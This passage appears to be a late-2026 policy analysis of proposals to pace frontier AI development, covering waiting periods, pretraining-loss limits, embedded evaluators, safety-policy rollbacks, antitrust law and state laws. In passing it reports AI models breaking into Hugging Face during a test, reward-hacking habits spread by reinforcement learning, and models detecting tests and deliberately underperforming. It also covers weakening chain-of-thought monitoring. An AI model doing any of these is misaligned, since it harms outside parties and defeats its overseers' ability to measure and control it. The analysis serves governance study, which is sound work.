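| What must a checker see? | Records of how the developer uses the model | The model, its training data and its training methods |

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

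On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced four measures. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei described the company's voluntary actions as first steps toward following the legislation he was proposing.

- Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build more capable ones.
- It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January.
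- It is holding back new frontier models from general release.
- It moved more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

The 14-day wait most directly affects recursive self-improvement, but it may not slow a company much. Suppose a company finishes a model every 45 days and each one helps build the next. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes charts Anthropic published in December that show three unreleased models, from August, September and November, with about that spacing. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If they work 80% as fast with it, they do 11.2 days' worth of work in the 14 days and lose 2.8. The cycle grows from 45 days to 47.8, so the company moves at 94% of its old pace, which is close to the reduction from 90 to 85 km/h in Häggström's comparison.

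The 80% figure is a guess. If new models help more, so that researchers work only half as fast with the previous one, the company's pace falls to 87%. A waiting period therefore slows a company most when AI contributes most to its research, which is when supporters of pacing want it to.

Postponing pretraining delays the next model, but engineers keep improving their methods in the meantime. If those improvements make training 10% more efficient each month, a run that starts two months late gets 21% more out of the same computing power.

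The hold on general release has a different drawback. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's internal model from November scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Under the new rules, researchers may use such a model to build its successor after two weeks, but the public can't examine it until the hold ends. Supporters of early release would call this an overhang. Moving staff doesn't have this drawback, and it is the only one of the four measures that adds directly to the work of finding and fixing faults.

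### What fits into 14, 60 or 90 days

Proposed legal waiting periods range from 60 to 90 days. The table compares the three lengths with the kinds of review described in earlier sections.

| Review | Time needed | Fits 14 days | Fits 60 days | Fits 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of attempts to defeat safeguards, by 13 testers | 10 working days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A trial of a harm that appears after six weeks of use | 6 weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
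| An investigation like METR's at Anthropic | 11 weeks | No | No | Yes |
| An outside review as slow as METR's of the July models | 16 weeks | No | No | No |

METR was studying a whole company, and evaluators who already work there could examine one more model faster. But the table also leaves out the time needed for repairs. If testers find a serious fault on day 12 of a 14-day wait, engineers have two days to retrain the model and test it again. Two weeks is enough to repeat familiar tests on each new model, while 60 to 90 days would also leave time to fix any faults that testers find.

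When models arrive quickly, a longer wait can outlast the development of the next model. In the example above, researchers who had only the previous model would finish the next one in about 56 days, so with a 60-day wait they would complete a successor before they could use its predecessor. They would spend part of each cycle with a model two generations old, which would reduce the company's pace to about 80%, or somewhat lower with a 90-day wait. Evaluators would then have two or more models to review at once.

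A wait of any length also needs rules about what starts and extends it. If the clock starts when training ends, a developer could start using an unfinished version before then. If only "new" models have to wait, a developer could avoid the wait by making many small updates. If nobody has the power to extend the wait, it will end on schedule even if testers find something alarming. The warning signs before the Hugging Face incident didn't stop OpenAI's evaluation either.

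### Pretraining loss

Limiting the pace of new models requires a measure of how capable a model is, and OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and becomes large as p approaches zero.

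Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is 1.03. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average, here about 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Researchers measure loss on text kept out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorizing. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains that OpenAI's published figures come from predicting unseen computer code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of these figures. The last two columns below convert them, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

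| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

These small differences multiply over a passage. For a typical 100-token stretch of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a probability about three million times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91.

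Prediction is also a form of compression, because a file can store likely tokens in fewer bits. At a loss of 0.91, each token takes about 1.3 bits on average, and at 0.76 it takes about 1.1. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that other AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor, and that progress in compression is therefore the key to understanding progress in AI.

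Limits based on loss have two practical advantages. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, turns the raw model into an agent. Loss also reflects gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and that outsiders often overestimate the figure.

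### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to work less well as loss falls, and he expects models to get better at recognizing tests. Unlike a fixed waiting period, his proposal ties the speed of development to the quality of oversight, as the general argument for pacing requires. For example, developers would wait three months if researchers took that long to reach the milestone.

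Pachocki did not say what score the first limit should be, or who would decide that developers had met a milestone. Some of his colleagues at OpenAI said afterwards that the company was not making a specific proposal. He wrote that he didn't know which capabilities would appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Any particular limit is partly arbitrary, because loss can show that a model predicts better without showing whether it can break into a hospital's network.

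The milestone also needs a numerical threshold. For example, developers might have to show that a new monitor catches 95 out of 100 planted violations by a model that knows how the monitor works. In a comment on the proposal on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Developers who couldn't meet a milestone would face an indefinite halt, which would give them a strong incentive to accept weaker evidence.

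### How soon a limit would apply

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR by fitting two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months instead of 2.7 years, so developers would have little time to agree on a limit at that level.

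The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by fixing its problems, applying two years of ordinary research at once and using computing power it had built up in the meantime. On this account, the steep fall would end once OpenAI had used up this backlog. gw did not claim to have proved this, but thought METR should have included it as the default explanation.

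Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models are almost three years apart. This fits gw's account of a long stall. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artifact, but doubts it himself, though OpenAI concedes that its set of unseen code is small.

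If gw is right, OpenAI's researchers kept finding better methods while pretraining stalled, and loss dropped quickly once the company could use them. A limit that held loss in place for two years while research continued would risk a similarly quick drop when it ended.

### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

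The first is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches skills such as solving scientific problems and writing programs. Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
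|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It would also have let OpenAI gain 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 without coming noticeably closer to the limit.

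Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports his view that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

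An auditor would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They suggest that auditors read the training data and algorithms, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. Some cases would remain unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, which would also change its loss.

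The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The results of *Countdown-Code* support the concern, since reinforcement learning made a rare habit of cheating common. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that Anthropic also raised the risk that laboratories could use the delay to find better ways to train.

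Larsen and colleagues accept most of this and still favor the proposal. They think reinforcement learning alone could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They see this as a reason to add further limits. They also argue that stored-up progress makes a delay harmful only if the later burst of speed outweighs the time people gained. They would prefer a rule that also restricts research into better pretraining methods.

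### Tokenizers

Companies can't yet compare their losses directly, because each measures them on its own code. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower.

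Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 117 on the same 100 words. One splits the words into 130 tokens, for a loss of 0.90 per token, and the other into 160 tokens, for a loss of 0.73. A lower limit of 0.75 per token would stop only the second model. Dividing by the number of words instead fixes this, because it gives 1.17 for both.

OpenAI's staff replied to Manheim that the adjustment was easy. Manheim's complaint was more about fairness, because a company that wants a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test data. The third party would have to keep the data secret, since a company with access could train on it or deliberately avoid anything similar.

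### A limit is also an incomplete objective

A limit on loss has the same flaw as the objectives it is meant to give people time to fix, because loss is a proxy for danger and developers competing under the limit would optimize around it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot takes resources from whatever its proxy leaves out. Developers would instead move computing power and staff into whatever the limit leaves out, such as reinforcement learning.

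The remedy is again to revise the limit as people see how developers respond. Pachocki's series of limits allows for this, and Larsen and colleagues hope that a first standard will be easier to amend than to create. But regulators would have to act quickly. If OpenAI could gain 22 points at almost constant loss, reviewing the rule every few years would be too slow.

Besides loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss.

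How regulators combine the measures would matter as much as which ones they choose. Suppose a model scores 80, 80, 80 and 140 on four measures, each with a limit of 100. The average is 95, so a rule based on the average would let the developer continue, while a rule that applied each limit separately would stop it. Separate limits are harder to evade but would cause more false alarms.

Behavioral tests can underestimate a model's capabilities if the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms. Pretraining loss is less vulnerable to this because pretraining rewards every correct prediction.

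Stein-Perlman would rather limit AI research directly by capping the computing power companies may use for it. His second choice is a delay before deployment, like Anthropic's 14-day one. Both avoid some problems with measuring capability, but Larsen and colleagues note that nearly every method of slowing AI leaves something in reserve. Limits on loss leave unused training methods, limits on computing power for research leave computing power that companies can switch back to research, and waiting periods leave finished models.

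### Embedded evaluators and what they may publish

Someone inside the company has to check compliance with any of these rules, because the evidence is in the company's private records. Otherwise, a company could break a 14-day wait without any outsider noticing. Amodei proposes evaluators embedded in companies. He wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with some, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, had advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic plans to use several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

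METR had such access when it assessed research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model.

METR bases its main estimate, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, partly on scores from the capability index. Bot Mutiny reports that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

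Suppose a law stopped development when a company's progress reached twice its earlier rate. Anthropic could continue if the law used the central estimate of 1.9, but would have to stop if it used the upper end of the interval. Lawmakers would have to choose the figure in advance, because a company will argue for whichever one lets it continue.

Evaluators may also disagree about why progress sped up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments that began that year, offers a rival explanation of METR's finding. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If both changes had the same cause, Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, and AI agents that help with research may have contributed less than METR's guess of 80%. A limit meant to prevent recursive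 self-improvement would then have stopped progress that had a different cause.

Outsiders can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions. The company's stated reason, quoted by METR, was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Any system of pacing faces this difficulty, because the details that would best show how fast a company is moving, such as which methods work and what limits its progress, are also the ones its rivals would most like to have. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

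Even with redactions, METR's access corrected a misleading impression. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The private version added that the company's overall speedup might plausibly exceed two, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it suggested that the speedup was further below two than the private figures indicated.

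An earlier review, METR (2026), examined Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and it judged the survey weak evidence in any case. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because there were no public reports that the model had automated research in any major field. It expected Anthropic to update the public version of its argument.

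Companies can sometimes publish more than they first think. OpenAI released its loss figures even though, as Pachocki acknowledged, they show competitors more clearly where it stands. Anthropic followed within two weeks. For evidence that has to stay private, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. A regulator with the same access could enforce a limit without publishing trade secrets.

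An agreement between companies is harder to verify, because each company would have to accept a judgment about its rivals without seeing the evidence. Sending the same evaluators to every company would help. They could use the same method at each one and tell each company only whether the others had kept to the limit.

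## Whether slowdowns survive commercial competition

Evaluators can report whether a company kept to a limit, but they can't stop it from changing the limit. Developers usually promise restraint when it requires little sacrifice. The promise matters later, when a rival is about to overtake them or customers want a better model than the developers sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety policies to allow for these situations.

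### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, meaning it could open up new routes to severe harm, the company also needs safeguards while developing it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably meaning more protective than its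 rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

The company presented the clause as a response to changes at the frontier, and the reasoning seems to be that strict safeguards protect fewer people once a similar system without them is available. This makes sense for deliberate misuse, because an attacker will choose the unprotected system, but much less sense for a model that causes harm on its own. If two companies each run an unsafe model with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the second model nearly doubles the risk, from 1% to about 2%. Similarly, OpenAI's models would have broken into Hugging Face whatever safeguards its rivals used.

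Such clauses can also spread one company's low standards to the others. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100, most companies are at 80, and one releases a dangerous model at 40. Every company with a similar clause could then drop to just above 40.

The framework has also slowed OpenAI down. In August 2026, the company had early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and the Hugging Face incident as background to the slowdown. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and suspended its largest planned run, but continued smaller runs. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that it also moved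 resources to safety. No rival had agreed to a similar slowdown.

OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers because of the pause. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by September 11, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers for its $200 plan. A company that is short of computing power loses less by suspending a training run, since it may be able to use the chips to serve customers.

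### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their capabilities outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

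Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy states of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's reason is close to Karnofsky's argument against dropping out. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

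Anthropic (2026) also cited trouble with its own tests when explaining the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Supporters of pacing would call this uncertainty a reason to slow down, but Anthropic gave it as one of the reasons its old policy no longer worked. The others were slow government action and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone, such as protection against the best state hackers.

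Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to change course once he hears the Sirens. A company that expects competition to tempt it later has the same reason to bind itself in advance.

Some promises in the July 2026 version of the policy still depend on competitors. The first two rows below concern models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

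| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every rival | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
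| A close rival has weak or unknown safeguards | Nothing specific |

The last situation may be the most likely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For that situation, Anthropic says only in general terms that it would "strongly consider pausing".

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In Anthropic's defense, it changed the policy openly and before reaching the higher capability levels that worried it. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw before it applies, and mutual slowing in the two-player game described earlier depends on that reliance.

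Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, although none of these promises clearly required it to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown restraint in 2026, but each kept the freedom to end that restraint.

### After the endorsements

The day before Amodei's September essay appeared, Siddiqui reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary joint pause with OpenAI's staff. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours, but their commitments varied. Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access that Anthropic would give them, and said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed work. Berkowitz quotes Musk as saying "Dario is right", which did not commit SpaceX to any action.

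Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more reserved. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Nadella supported independent evaluators but also wanted companies to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI".

The companies kept releasing models. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth release in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

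| Company | Main releases after September 12 | What it delayed or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Four models in the seven weeks to November 18 | Opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users in October |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November | Postponed its share sale |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, available by mid-November | Postponed pretraining its next model and paused general release of new frontier models |

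This list is weak evidence that the endorsements were insincere. Amodei asked for capabilities to improve more slowly and wrote that progress would "still seem fast". Nobody agreed to release fewer models. A company that releases four models, each two points better than the last, improves no faster than one that releases a single model eight points better over the same period, and supporters of iterative deployment would prefer the four small steps. The developers had probably begun work on most of these models before September.

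Capability scores are better evidence of a slowdown than the number of releases. In October, Artificial Analysis found that Carbon scored nine points above the previous Gemini model on its index. That doesn't suggest a slowdown at Google, but two models are too few to show a trend. Evaluators could compare how fast each company's best model improved in the years before and after September 2026. They would have to include models that companies use only internally, since a company could otherwise appear to slow down by releasing less.

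The endorsements changed little in the first few weeks. Among the three companies in the table, the first new delay to training came eleven weeks after the essay, from Anthropic, which had proposed pacing. By then, Anthropic also had less to lose from a delay than it would have earlier. On November 17, Artificial Analysis ranked its Fable 5.2 above every other public model, so the company could hold back its next model without falling behind at once.

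Voluntary testing also proved easy to skip. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test the safeguards on Fable 5. The news came out around the time Amodei was asking every frontier company to let in outside evaluators.

### Revenue, debts and the share price

Anthropic has strong financial reasons not to slow deployment. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives figures from a securities filing. Revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%. The company had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of which was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

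The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The share sale in November raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That would cover only about 9% of the commitments. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, and better models are the most obvious way to achieve that.

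By a rough calculation, a six-week delay could cost a company of Anthropic's present size almost $3 billion a quarter in revenue. If revenue grows by 47% a quarter, it grows by about 19% in six weeks, so a company whose whole growth curve slipped by six weeks would earn about 16% less at any given time. The real loss could be far smaller, because customers can still buy the existing models and a postponed training run affects sales only months later. It could be larger if customers left for a rival and stayed there.

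*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial." Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) takes the gap as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait. It may also shorten it, since Parekh reports that he describes all of Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

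Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports a rise of about 7% when the market opened on November 30. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the early rise at about 8%, to $98.85. The previous week, the shares had dipped below their initial offering price of $83.

The 8% rise to $98.85 doesn't show that investors reward caution. It implies a price of about $91.50 beforehand, so the shares had already recovered from their dip. They had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumors about an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend. Some investors may also have expected Amodei's proposed laws to burden competitors more than Anthropic. An economist would at least need to compare the rise with that of other AI shares the same morning to separate these explanations.

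The reaction also concerned a delay of six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. No company with Anthropic's commitments could accept a slowdown that long on its own and expect its shareholders not to object.

### A stock exchange that slows itself

Financial markets have a longer record of businesses that slow themselves. When a share's price rises on one exchange, the fastest traders try to buy it at the old price on another before the seller can update the offer. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studies these races using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade. Each large company's shares had about one race a minute, typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths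 of a second, and races accounted for about 20% of trading. Each race was worth very little, but the paper estimates that together they were worth around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

IEX, a US stock exchange, protects its customers from these races by sending incoming orders through a long coil of optical fiber, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During the delay, its computers detect the new price elsewhere and update certain customers' orders, so the old price is gone by the time the fast trader's order arrives. The delay is 35 to 70 times as long as a typical race.

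IEX became an exchange in 2016 and has kept its delay, which shows that a business can slow itself for years and survive. But its share of US trading has generally been about 2% to 3%. NYSE American, a small rival, copied the delay in 2017 and removed it in 2019. Fast traders can still compete on speed elsewhere, so IEX has not slowed the market as a whole.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. Arriving a millionth of a second earlier would then rarely matter. If a rule made every exchange do this, none would lose fast traders to another, and traders would have much less reason to spend money on speed.

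Like IEX's delay, Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only the company that adopted it, but Anthropic has a weaker reason to keep it. IEX's delay gets its customers better prices, which attracts some of the business IEX needs. Most of the benefit of safer AI development, however, goes to people who aren't Anthropic's customers. A company can therefore sustain a small delay by itself, but a long one probably needs a rule that also binds its competitors.

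### Antitrust law

Companies can't simply write such a rule themselves. US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could be one. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

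Competitors may lawfully do the same thing if each decides independently, so the subscribers would have to show that the endorsements reflected an agreement and not just separate opinions. An agreement would be harder to defend. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, low prices would lead to unsafe work. The court held that competitors can't justify such a restriction by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

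Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They may both be right, about different measures. A company can slow down alone without a waiver, but it needs legal protection to agree with its rivals on a common limit, such as the one Pachocki proposed.

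In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would show companies which agreements the government is likely to challenge, but customers could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses. An exemption passed by Congress could block such suits, but companies might use the protected talks to fix prices or keep out new competitors.

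OpenAI wants to keep some competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards. They also wrote that competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". A law setting the same limit for every frontier developer would fit both aims. Companies would obey the law rather than make a deal with one another, and they could still compete on price and quality.

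### The White House Accord and state laws

In mid-September, ABC News listed President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. On September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

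Shared deadlines help with the competitive problem, because no company has to pay for an auditor while its main rivals pay nothing. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors will start work a month before anyone has to settle the minimum standards. The deadlines also don't limit how fast companies build or use new models.

State laws are binding. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

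| Law | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

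None of these laws sets a pace either, but they can make it harder for a company to break its promises. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If they change a framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This rule allows a retreat like Anthropic's in February as long as the company explains it.

A company can also keep its most demanding promises out of the legally required document. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance framework. If a promise to delay appeared only in the voluntary policy, breaking it would probably not violate the state's law. If lawmakers made every published promise enforceable, companies might promise less.

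The penalties are small compared with the money at stake. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. A regulator that could block a release for a month would have far more influence.

### Lawsuits, employees and customers

Liability can make waiting profitable even if no rival waits. Suppose a two-week delay would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. A company that had to pay for all the damage would expect to save $100 million by waiting, so it should wait if the delay costs less than that. If the law capped its liability at $1 billion, it would expect to save only $10 million and might deploy without the delay. Amodei has asked that compliance with a new safety law not protect companies from lawsuits, which would help preserve this incentive.

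Amodei relies more on what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company attracts people and its rivals copy it. When a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei wrote that after a few recruits did this, the other companies almost always became much more interested. This is his own account, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy. Companies can also copy weaker promises, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now make exceptions that depend on what competitors do.

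Employees and activists also put pressure on Anthropic. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its delay. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on November 19, the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The delay came eleven days later. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted it, and we can't tell from the timing whether the criticism did.

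Customers may be less reliable. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they are on time and haven't crashed. But airline passengers have an obvious reason to care about crashes, while much of the harm from an AI system can fall on outsiders. An OpenAI test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing directly.

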